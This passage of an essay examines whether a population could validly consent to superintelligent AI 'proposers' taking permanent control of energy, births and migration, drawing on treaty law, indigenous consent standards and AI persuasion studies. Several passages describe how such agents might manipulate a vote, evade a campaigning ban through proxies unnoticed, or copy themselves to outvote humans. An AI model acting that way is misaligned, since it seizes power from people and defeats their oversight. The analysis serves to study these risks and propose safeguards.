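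The population is not under the proposers' authority when it first votes on the plan, so the Court's third step might not apply then, but it would apply to every later vote. Suppose that after ten years the proposers also ask for control over schools, and 80% of adults say yes. By then the proposers would control everyone's electricity and decide who could have children. An outside judge should trust that vote less than one with the same result held before the plan began.

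The Court treated the Mauritian people as a single unit. The islanders had no separate say in 1965. In May 2025, Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty to recognize Mauritian sovereignty and keep the base under a 99-year lease. Many Chagossians complained that the two governments had again decided without them.

### One treaty with two meanings

On February 6, 1840, about forty Māori chiefs signed a treaty with Britain at Waitangi in New Zealand. By the end of the year, more than 500 chiefs had signed, nearly all of them on copies written in Māori. The missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated the English draft overnight.

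In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty." In the Māori text, they gave the Queen *kāwanatanga*, a word based on the English "governor" and closer in meaning to "governorship" than to "sovereignty." The English text guaranteed them possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Māori text promised them *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs, over their lands, villages and treasured things. A chief who read the Māori text could reasonably believe that a governor would control the settlers while he kept his authority over his own people.

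When Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, Māori outnumbered European settlers by around forty to one and were not obviously the weaker side. By 1858 settlers were the majority, and the colonial government increasingly acted on the meaning of the English text. A population that signs an ambiguous agreement with superintelligent proposers should likewise expect the stronger side to decide what it means, and power is likely to shift toward the proposers after the vote.

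New Zealand created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, and authorized it to consider both the English and Māori texts. The tribunal concluded in 2014 that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty, but had agreed to share power with the governor, each side having its own sphere. The government, which is not bound by most of the tribunal's recommendations, replied that the Crown still had sovereignty.

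In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court held that judges should read treaties with Native American nations as the Native signatories would naturally have understood them, because American negotiators had written the treaties in their own language with the help of skilled lawyers and interpreters. The same rule would suit the plan, since its proposers would draft it. If people understood "the final say over births" to mean a national limit, the proposers could not use the phrase to decide which couples may have children. But the rule helps only when people had a definite understanding of the words, because otherwise a judge has no shared meaning to enforce.

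### Free, prior and informed consent

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples contains the most developed modern standard for the consent of a people. The General Assembly adopted it on September 13, 2007, by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty does.

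The declaration requires "free, prior and informed consent" in several places but does not define these words. A UN workshop had already explained what each word involves in 2005. The table applies the workshop's explanation to the plan.

| Word | What it requires | How the plan scores |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No coercion, intimidation or manipulation | Fails in version 2, and in version 4 if the proposers owe rescue; could pass in versions 1 and 3 |
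| Prior | People hear of the proposal well before anyone authorizes or starts it, and have the time their own way of deciding takes | Passes on order, since the vote comes first; probably fails on time, since the proposers set the 90 days |
| Informed | People learn the proposal's scope, pace, duration and reversibility, the reasons for it, and its likely effects | Passes on duration and reversibility; fails on the scope and effects of later decisions about births and migration |
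| Consent | People take part through representatives they have freely chosen, and can say no | Could pass in version 1 if the proposers would respect a refusal |

The plan does better on reversibility than one might expect, because the workshop required only that people know whether they can undo a project. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization set a stricter standard in its 2016 guidance, which says that a people may withdraw its consent at any stage. No version of the plan meets this standard.

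Governments disagree with many Indigenous groups about whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives a people a veto. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 requires states to prevent hazardous materials from being stored on their land without it. But for new laws and for mining or other projects, Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. Some governments read this as a duty to seek consent, but not necessarily to get it. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, wrote in 2009 that Article 19 does not create a general veto, but that the need for consent grows with a measure's impact. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required actual consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory.

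Permanent control over births and migration would affect a people at least as deeply as relocation. Under either Anaya's approach or the Inter-American Court's, the proposers would therefore need the people's consent, and good-faith consultation would not be enough. The declaration allows some limits on its rights when they are strictly necessary to protect the rights of others. The proposers could invoke this exception for the two million children, but it would hardly cover powers that outlast the danger.

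### When no court stands over the stronger party

In all these cases, the stronger party was human, and other humans could judge what it had done. An Admiralty judge could ask experienced sailors what a tow was worth. To correct the plan's terms, a judge would have to know how much control over energy the rescue required, and might have no one to ask except the proposers.

The judges also had some power to enforce their decisions. The *Timor*'s owners had to go to court because they had already delivered the pilgrims and still wanted their £4,000. The court could protect the other side just by refusing to order payment. Under the plan, the population would perform first, which was Hobbes's worry. The proposers would not need a court's help to keep control.

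International bodies have had less power over strong states. A tribunal set up under an agreement with the United States awarded the Bikinians more than $563 million in 2001, but its fund could pay only a tiny fraction. Britain at first rejected the Chagos opinion, even after the General Assembly voted 116 to 6 that it should leave within six months. It changed its position only after years of diplomatic pressure. Mauritius had gained allies and a vote of its own since 1965, so it was better able to object than Ramgoolam had been. A population under the proposers might grow weaker over time, and so less able to object.

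When the International Law Commission was drafting Article 52, critics argued that a rule against coerced treaties would be useless, because the threat that made a country sign would also make it comply. The Commission answered that the United Nations provided a framework for applying the rule. That answer works only if other states can jointly pressure the state that made the threat. Human states might be unable to pressure superintelligent proposers, even by acting together. A court of equally capable non-human agents could help only if people had good reason to believe it was independent of the proposers.

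## Can people understand and freely judge a superior mind's proposal?

Even if nobody has threatened the population and a fair court could hold the proposers to their terms, people might still be unable to judge the plan. They may not be able to follow the reasoning behind it, they may know too little about what they would be accepting, and the proposers may have shaped people's opinion of it.

### Opaque and incomprehensible reasoning

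Rost's example of reasoning that is opaque but not incomprehensible is COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores in sentencing but required warnings about its limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but defendants could not inspect it because its developer claimed trade secret protection. A change in the law could fix that. The obstacle with a neural network is technical, because engineers can see every number inside it but often cannot say what the numbers do. Better tools may overcome this too.

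Full disclosure would not make incomprehensible reasoning understandable, just as ten years of access to a law library would not teach a dog about tax. Rost contrasts such reasoning with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind.

Some reasoning looks incomprehensible only because it is long. Suppose the case for the plan has 100 million steps, each simple enough for an adult to check in a minute. One person working eight hours a day would need about 570 years. The 8 million adults could share the work and finish in under 15 minutes, but nobody would grasp the whole argument, and each would rely on all the others. The barrier to understanding is permanent only if some steps use ideas that no human could learn and human minds stay roughly as they are.

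### Danaher and Volkov on rule by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worries about something less exotic than the proposers. By "algocracy" he means government in which computer algorithms organize the information behind decisions, and so limit how far people can take part in those decisions or understand them. Humans may still be formally in charge. His illustration is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so that very different products lie side by side. The workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could go the same way, one useful system at a time. His argument is short:

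1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks that respecting citizens as moral equals requires letting them examine the factors behind a decision, though not every detail. He doesn't think it is enough for them to know roughly what a system is for. The plan would probably fail his standard. If the proposers refused to let a couple have a child, the couple would know that the rule was meant to keep everyone alive, but not why it had been applied to them.

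Danaher would weigh the loss of comprehension against the benefits of algorithms, which can catch tax evaders and help run electricity grids, and may be less biased than officials. He therefore does not conclude that people should resist every such system. Someone who accepts his premises could still think that a fall in the risk of extinction from 30% to 3% outweighs the loss.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads rulers to commit further wrongs by violating the public's rights or their own obligations. Suppose an official rejects a visa application without explanation. The applicant cannot tell whether the official took a bribe or mixed up two files, and she has no stated reason to challenge on appeal. Volkov then argues that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in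 the relevant sense, so the standards by which we would condemn the official apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule is legitimate.

This reply does little to defend the proposers. Software that sorts visa applications has no duty to explain its decisions, but proposers who claim rights under an agreement must accept that they have duties too, so their opacity can wrong people just as the official's does.

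In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar holds that, with rare exceptions, the powerful can rule legitimately only if they can explain their decisions to the people on whose behalf they act. Explanations let the public check whether rulers followed the right rules and treated like cases alike. Lazar compares a society that follows guidance it cannot understand to a man who lives by his horoscope, which he calls "voluntary servitude." The man would not be running his own life even if his horoscope were always right, so the comparison still applies to superintelligent agents, though their guidance may be more reliable than a horoscope.

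### What patients take on trust

People can validly consent to something they do not fully understand. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and patients validly consent to them every day, although scientists still do not fully know how they work. A patient needs to know what will happen to her, for example, that she will be unconscious for two hours, may feel sick afterward, and has a very small chance of dying. She should also know her alternatives, including doing nothing.

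A patient can't check her anesthetist's figures, but she has good reasons to rely on him. The population would have fewer reasons to rely on the superintelligent agents making the proposal.

| What supports the reliance | In medicine | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Other doctors examine the anesthetist and can end his career | Humans could test the proposers only on problems whose answers humans can check |
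| Second opinions | The patient can ask a doctor with no stake in the operation | Possible only if independent agents of similar ability exist |
| Liability | She or her family can sue for negligence | A court would need power over the proposers, and there might be no survivors to sue |
| Past cases | The risk he quotes comes from a very large number of earlier operations | No population has tried the plan before |
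| Stopping | She can refuse further treatment | The plan is permanent |

The population could build weaker versions of some of these safeguards. It could license the proposers for one subject at a time, beginning with electricity, where mistakes show up quickly. In place of liability, the proposers could leave something they value, such as the hardware they run on, with human custodians and forfeit it if they broke the terms. That would work only if the proposers could not take it back.

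The lack of past cases is harder to remedy. The 3% figure is a forecast about something that has never happened, and even honest proposers could be wrong. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they have misunderstood the danger and the plan does nothing, the risk under the plan is 5.7%, nearly double their forecast. In medicine, people can volunteer for an untried operation, provided the surgeon tells them how little anyone knows about it. The proposers would likewise have to say how uncertain their figure is.

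Without any of these supports, voting for the plan would be a little like clicking "I agree" on a website. Lazar calls agreement to digital platforms' terms "junk consent," partly because the platforms also affect many people who never agreed.

### Actions that nobody can foresee

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that better institutions would not solve the problem. He has argued in interviews that building superintelligence is an experiment on all of humanity, and that its subjects could not give informed consent even if someone asked them. The argument is roughly this:

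1. People can consent only to what they understand.
2. Nobody can predict what a system much more intelligent than humans will do.
3. So nobody can consent to being subject to such a system.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy supports the second step with a short proof. If a person could predict a superintelligent system's decisions, she could make the same decisions, so she would be as intelligent as the system. That contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. But the proof shows only that she can't predict *all* its decisions. A beginner at chess can't foresee all of a grandmaster's moves, but she can be confident that he will take an undefended queen and that he will win.

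The first step of Yampolskiy's argument is also too strong. People often consent to things they can't predict, as when a patient lets a surgeon deal with whatever he finds. Her consent is valid because they both understand its limits. If he is removing her appendix, he may stop unexpected bleeding, but he may not take out a healthy kidney. The argument is therefore strong against a "final say" over births, which has no such limits, but much weaker against a fixed ceiling on electricity use for 20 years.

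In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer gives a reason to doubt that people could set the right limits. He argues that a superintelligent system would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that don't fit human concepts well. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer writes fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants.

In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognize. When a deadly fungus spreads, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that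 some ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer is not sure there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case, since they would have to be different creatures to understand the question. His doubt also applies to the wishes that Yudkowsky calls distant.

Conitzer is writing about how to instruct a superintelligent system, but the population would face a similar dilemma when it votes. It may lose the equivalent of the antifungal if it limits the proposers to what people can understand, and it may be agreeing to the equivalent of anteater farms if it doesn't.

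Unlike ants, though, people know there are things they do not understand, and they can make rules about them. They could require the proposers to stop and ask before doing anything they could not explain. They could also ask how much less the plan would achieve under this rule. If the plan reduced the risk to 10% instead of 3%, 700,000 more people would be expected to die, and the population could reasonably accept or reject the rule.

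The gap may also turn out to be smaller than the one between humans and ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will only ever be somewhat ahead of the best human experts, so that people could follow its reasons with enough effort and help. He sees little reason to be confident of this, noting that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

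Even people who can understand a plan may not judge it freely. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means giving people reasons and leaving them to decide. Deception means deliberately giving them false beliefs, whether by lying or by selecting facts that mislead. Manipulation is harder to define, but philosophers often describe it as influence that bypasses people's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, and it need not involve any falsehood.

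The proposers would be persuading people if they published the assumptions behind the 3% figure and answered criticism, and deceiving them if they hid a calculation that put the figure at 15%. Scheduling the vote for the week after an earthquake, or sending every parent lifelike films of their own children dying, would be manipulation even if the danger was real.

Deception cancels consent if people agreed because of the false belief it created. Manipulation probably can too, but it comes in degrees, and few human elections are free of it. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes an ideal in which only the "unforced force of the better argument" changes people's minds, and adds that this ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

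Making forty factual claims in fifteen minutes is a borderline case, because the speaker is giving reasons, but faster than any listener can check them. One test is whether the listener would have been less convinced if more of the claims had been false. If not, she is responding to the number of claims rather than their merits.

### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group.

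The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The models' claims were mostly accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate. The researchers estimated that an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

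Rand also worked on an election study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

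Scientific American reports stronger results in Canada and Poland. The largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. Voters probably have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about an unfamiliar ballot question, and few questions would be less familiar than the plan. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that such chatbots can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful. Nature Asia points out that the effects in a real campaign might differ because the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, though their opinions shifted despite this knowledge.

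*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports more modest shifts of 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for conversation or tailored arguments over a single generic message. The larger British experiments also found little benefit from tailoring, but a clear benefit from conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants to test directly whether AI persuades better than people do. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results, even though they could see what the AI would have said in their place. Among people who began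 by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It answered in under a second with almost 300 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. By the test above, these listeners were responding largely to volume.

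AI can also change what people do. It was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting participants to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

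### A majority that might not last

Such a large but short-lived effect is especially worrying in a vote on something permanent. Suppose 45% of adults support the plan, and just before the vote the proposers talk with everyone who opposes it. If they persuade 48% of these opponents, as AI did in the 2026 experiments, support rises to 71%. If the new support then fades as the participants' attitudes did, total support falls to 49% within a year, but the proposers keep their power.

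A yes vote after such a campaign would also be weaker evidence that the plan is good. If voters would accept a good plan 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time without a campaign, someone who was 50% confident that the plan was good should become 67% confident after a yes vote. If a campaign raised those acceptance rates to 95% and 85%, she should become only 53% confident.

That does not prove the consent invalid, since people are normally bound by agreements that a skilled salesperson talked them into. The experiments also involved paid volunteers, who gave an AI model more attention than most voters might. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that psychology firmly limits how far anyone can change people's minds, and those limits would apply to the proposers too. But the AI models in these experiments had one short conversation with each participant and no control over anything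 else in their lives. Much more capable agents might have years, and might find methods that don't depend on volume.

### Safeguards and their limits

English law can presume undue influence from a relationship, without proof that it occurred. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave her property to its mother superior, under rules that discouraged her from seeking outside advice. The Court of Appeal was willing to apply the presumption, although it did not find that anyone had tricked her. She lost only because she had waited too long to claim. A recipient can rebut the presumption, usually by showing that the giver had independent advice. If the same rule applied to the plan, the proposers would have to show that people had made up their own minds.

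Rival AI advisers could supply independent advice. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. Such a debate could help with opaque reasoning, because a rival could point to the one step in a million that people should check. It would help much less if the disputed step used ideas that no human could follow. Voters who can't tell true claims from false ones might believe whichever adviser made more claims, so neither should be allowed to write more, or faster, than a person could.

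The advisers would need to be about as able as the proposers and independent of them. If they were weaker, they might do no better than the debaters did. If they came from the same developer, they might share the proposers' blind spots. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever supplies persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for. Advisers as able as the proposers might also want power for themselves.

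A second safeguard is a plain-language summary that the plan's opponents have checked. California's official voter guide prints arguments for and against each ballot measure, with a rebuttal to each. Opponents could insist that the summary's first page state that the plan is permanent, and they could spot phrases with two meanings, like those in the Treaty of Waitangi. But they can correct only the errors they can see, and no summary can describe decisions that the proposers have not yet made. Many voters would not read the summary, since a single vote among 8 million almost never changes the result. An independent body could therefore question a random sample of adults before the vote and postpone it if many did not know that the plan was permanent.

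Opponents could also warn people about the proposers' motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. But ChatGPT defended the consensus of academic economists, so warnings about motives can also turn people against good advice.

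The most direct remedy is to ban the proposers from campaigning. They would still have to speak, because only they can explain much of the plan, but they could answer written questions in public, with the same answers for everyone and no private conversations. In the British experiments, static messages were less persuasive than conversation, so this rule should reduce the proposers' influence without keeping information from anyone. Opponents could still campaign, even dishonestly, so they would need rules as well.

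A ban also comes too late if the proposers have spent years shaping opinion, and it does not limit their control of the agenda. They could evade it by working through human supporters or AI systems that people already consult, and investigators might never find out. A second vote a year later, with no contact in between, would at least show whether the majority had faded, unless the proposers secretly campaigned throughout that year. But waiting would also leave people exposed to the danger for another year.

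## Who must consent, and how are the answers counted?

Suppose the population votes on the plan freely and with a fair understanding of it. If 75% of the 8 million adults vote and 60% of those voters are in favor, 3.6 million people have said yes. That is a comfortable win, but it is only 45% of the adults and 36% of everyone alive. Whether it counts as the population's consent depends on who should have had a vote and how many of them must agree.

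### The boundary problem

A vote cannot decide who may vote in it, because somebody has to draw up the list of voters beforehand. An earlier vote on the list would need a list of its own. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that it was "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory" (quoted in Song 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). He reasoned that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group has to exist first.

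The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted that each people could decide for itself who belonged to it, even if it excluded women or members of another race. Dahl replied that, by that standard, Britain would have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. In the worked case, the authorities could take the vote from every woman young enough to have children, and Schumpeter's standard would give no grounds for calling the result undemocratic.

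Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, answers Whelan by distinguishing democracy as an ideal from democracy as a method of deciding. Voting cannot settle who gets to vote, but the ideal can give us reasons to include some people and not others. We need these reasons because sincere democrats can disagree about the electorate. In Arrhenius's example of Northern Ireland, a unionist and an Irish nationalist might both want a referendum, but in different territories. Someone has to apply the ideal to the plan, and it should not be the proposers, because they could choose the voters most likely to agree.

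### Affected people, subjects and citizens

Many democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Arrhenius supports this with an imaginary referendum in which Americans decide whether to test nuclear weapons over Nevada or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. They choose the border, and if only Americans should vote, there is nothing undemocratic about that choice.

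Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, takes the principle much further, giving people a vote if any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect them. He makes it this broad because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Under this rule, nearly everyone in the world should vote on nearly everything. Goodin thinks including people with nothing at stake does no harm, since they would vote at random and cancel one another out, though he admits that this fails if their votes follow a pattern.

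Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that having something at stake entitles a person to a vote. Job applicants care a great deal about who gets the job, but they don't sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee consider them fairly. For most cases, Miller prefers the principle that people should have a vote if they are subject to the rules. Enforced rules shape a person's life and expose her to domination, and a vote gives her some protection. Dahl's later formula similarly covered all adults subject to an association's binding decisions.

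Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the all-subjected principle, and suggest treating it as one part of the principle about affected people. Miller points out that the all-subjected principle tells us who should vote only once we know which territory and which subjects the rulers control. In the worked case, the plan itself would settle both.

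Song would keep the vote with the members of an existing state. She argues that democracy needs political equality, which states are best placed to secure, and enough solidarity for people to listen to one another. A different electorate for every decision would have neither.

To compare these views, suppose that 500,000 of the 8 million adults are foreign residents, that 250,000 citizens live abroad, and that a neighboring country has 30 million adults whose jobs and families depend on being able to cross the border.

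| Who votes | Size of the electorate |
|---|---|
| Existing citizens, including those abroad | 7.75 million |
| Adults subject to the plan | 8 million |
| Adults the plan affects | At least 38.25 million; for Goodin, nearly every adult in the world |

The yes side won by 1.2 million votes. Foreign residents would have cast about 375,000 of the 6 million votes, so excluding them could not change the result. Adding the citizens abroad could not change it either. But if 75% of the neighbors voted, and 53% of those voted no, their votes alone would defeat the plan. The population would then face a 30% chance of extinction because its neighbors wanted an open border.

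One response is to weight each person's vote by how much they stand to lose. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. If each neighbor's vote counted for a tenth of a resident's, the plan would pass. But somebody would have to measure what each person stood to lose, and the proposers would have the best information and a reason to distort it.

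Miller suggests the simpler approach of changing what the vote covers instead of who takes part. The population could remove migration from the plan and negotiate it with the neighbors by treaty. The neighbors would then have a say over the part that affects them most, without a veto over whether the population survives.

### Those who cannot answer

The two million children are subject to the plan and will live under it longest. Goodin notes that democracies already assume parents vote partly in their children's interests, and that some writers would make this explicit by giving parents extra votes. He suspects grandparents would be less self-interested. That may be especially true here, since parents young enough to have another child would also be voting on their own freedom. If adults cast votes on behalf of 75% of the children, about 90% of those 1.5 million votes would have to be against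 the plan to overturn the result.

Some of the children could answer for themselves. Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in its 2014 referendum on independence, partly because they would live with the result for so long. The case for asking them is even stronger when the plan is permanent.

People not yet born cannot vote. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised," and doubts that individual guardians could represent those in the distant future. He imagines a family in which everyone has two children and a new generation arrives every 30 years. After 300 years, one person has 256 descendants by his count, though ten doublings make 1,024. Nobody can be expected to know what so many strangers would want, or to feel about them as a parent does.

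Goodin would therefore protect future people by law, perhaps through a commissioner who could challenge decisions on their behalf. He thinks democracies must do this, and that today's voters may not bind later ones. A commissioner could reasonably let the present population accept a costly 20-year rescue, because without it there might be no later generations, but would have to object to the permanent powers.

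Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the all-affected principle. A well-known argument for a similar conclusion is that our choices change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy would produce different people rather than make the same people's lives better or worse. Control over births would do this more directly than almost any other policy. But people born under the plan would still be subject to it, and they could object to a ruler they cannot remove, even if they owed that ruler their existence.

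Other people are alive but out of reach. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk if someone built a superintelligent system. They conclude that she should also share the benefits. This seems fair, but compensating her is not the same as getting her permission. For most people like her, the remedy is to ask them, with interpreters and enough time, as the standard of free, prior and informed consent requires.

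Asking people for consent would sometimes harm them. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, because its inhabitants reject contact and may have little immunity to common diseases. If such a group lived in the population's territory, the proposers could protect it from the danger without its consent, as a rescuer helps an unconscious stranger. But they could not claim that the group had accepted their limits on births, so they should exempt its members from those limits.

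Animals can suffer from a plan but cannot agree to it. Courts sometimes let people speak for environmental interests, and Goodin treats this as a kind of guardianship. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose treating domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as communities with a claim to their own territory. Human representatives could object to an energy plan that flooded a valley full of deer. But the representatives' approval would show only that the plan treated the deer acceptably, because the deer would not have authorized anyone to carry it out.

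### Digital minds as voters

The population might also include digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. Beckman and Rosenberg (2022), in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that being affected by a decision, or subject to it, is not enough to entitle an entity to a vote. Its interests must also matter morally, and it must be able to make political judgments. A river meets neither condition and a deer meets only the first, but a sufficiently humanlike AI might meet both.

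*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma. She must obey laws and social rules, but she may not vote, own property or sign contracts, and her makers don't let her express political views because doing so might annoy customers. If Emma has a mind much like an adult human's, it is hard to justify giving her less say than a foreign resident.

Public opinion may be slow to accept this. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of experts whose median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind appears, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist. The median forecast for the share who would support civil rights for them, beyond basic protection from harm, was only 30%.

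Bentham's Bulldog thinks digital minds should have political rights and would eventually make nearly all decisions, because they could vastly outnumber humans. On this view, control could pass to digital minds without anyone agreeing to give up power. Humans would apply liberal principles to new members of society and become a minority, much as each generation loses control to the next.

But children take years to grow up, and nobody can produce a million of them to win an election. If a digital mind copied itself once a day, and each copy did the same, they would outnumber the 8 million adults on the 23rd day. The population has 90 days to answer, so the proposers could create a majority for their plan two months before the deadline.

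Bostrom and colleagues argue that a democracy in this position has three options, all of them unattractive:

1. It can deny equal votes to some persons, even if their minds are equivalent to human ones.
2. It can restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
3. It can let voting power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most copies.

One way to deny equal votes is to make a mind share its vote with its copies. If a mind made seven copies, each of the eight would have an eighth of a vote, so copying would bring no advantage. In the version Bostrom and colleagues describe, human parents would split their votes with their children too. After a few generations, someone from a large family would have much less say than an only child, although she had no part in her ancestors' choices. The economist Robin Hanson proposes giving more votes to minds that run faster.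 This would discourage people from making huge numbers of slow, cheap copies, but would favor those who could afford fast computers.

Weighting votes by what each voter stands to lose would not solve the problem either. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss minds that might have much stronger claims to resources and influence than any human. If one such mind stood to lose a thousand times as much as a human, it would get a thousand times as many votes.

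For a single vote on the plan, restricting who can join the electorate seems the least bad option. The population could close the register as of the day before the proposers made their offer. The only digital minds on it would be those that already existed and did not share an origin with the proposers. This would be unfair to some later minds, but a permanent plan would be unfair to them as well. The population could still protect every copy from abuse and deletion without giving each one a vote, just as it protects children who cannot vote.

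The register would also have to exclude fake voters. Audrey Tang (2026), formerly Taiwan's digital minister, warns that groups of coordinated AI agents can already simulate a public that people cannot tell from a real one. Even without minds or rights, such agents could distort the count by passing as people in an online consultation, so an official would have to check each voter in a way that the proposers could not fake.

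### Do the proposers have to agree as well?

The proposers would take on duties under the plan, so a complete agreement needs their consent too. Making the offer may not show that they consent. If a company trained them to offer themselves as rulers and gave them no way to refuse, the offer might really be the company's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should at least be able to refuse tasks for good reasons and to express a wish to leave their circumstances. Proposers who could do neither might be governing against their will, and the population would then be accepting forced labor as well as protection.

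If the proposers are free, a permanent arrangement is a problem for them too. A proposer that agrees to run the power stations this year might want to stop in two hundred years, and its copies and successors might never have agreed. If 1,000 proposers voted on the offer and 400 objected, the majority could not commit the 400 to service, just as a majority of adults could not consent for their neighbors. The proposers should be able to resign after giving notice, and the population would need to keep people trained to take over.

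The proposers are parties to the agreement, but that does not give them a vote on the population's answer. They would be much like Miller's job applicants, who can decline the job but not appoint themselves. Even if some of them had lived among the population for years and could vote in ordinary elections, they should not vote in this one. A town councilor who wants to sell land to the town can refuse to sell, but she has to leave the room when the council decides whether to buy.

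### How large a majority?

The same 3.6 million votes can mean acceptance or refusal, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Just over 3 million | Accepted |
| Majority of votes cast, including at least 40% of all adults | 3.2 million | Accepted |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 4 million | Refused |
| Majority of all adults | Just over 4 million | Refused |
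| Unanimity of all adults | 8 million | Refused |

Britain applied the 40% rule in 1979, when Scotland voted on having its own assembly. About 52% of voters said yes, but they were only 33% of the electorate, so the proposal failed.

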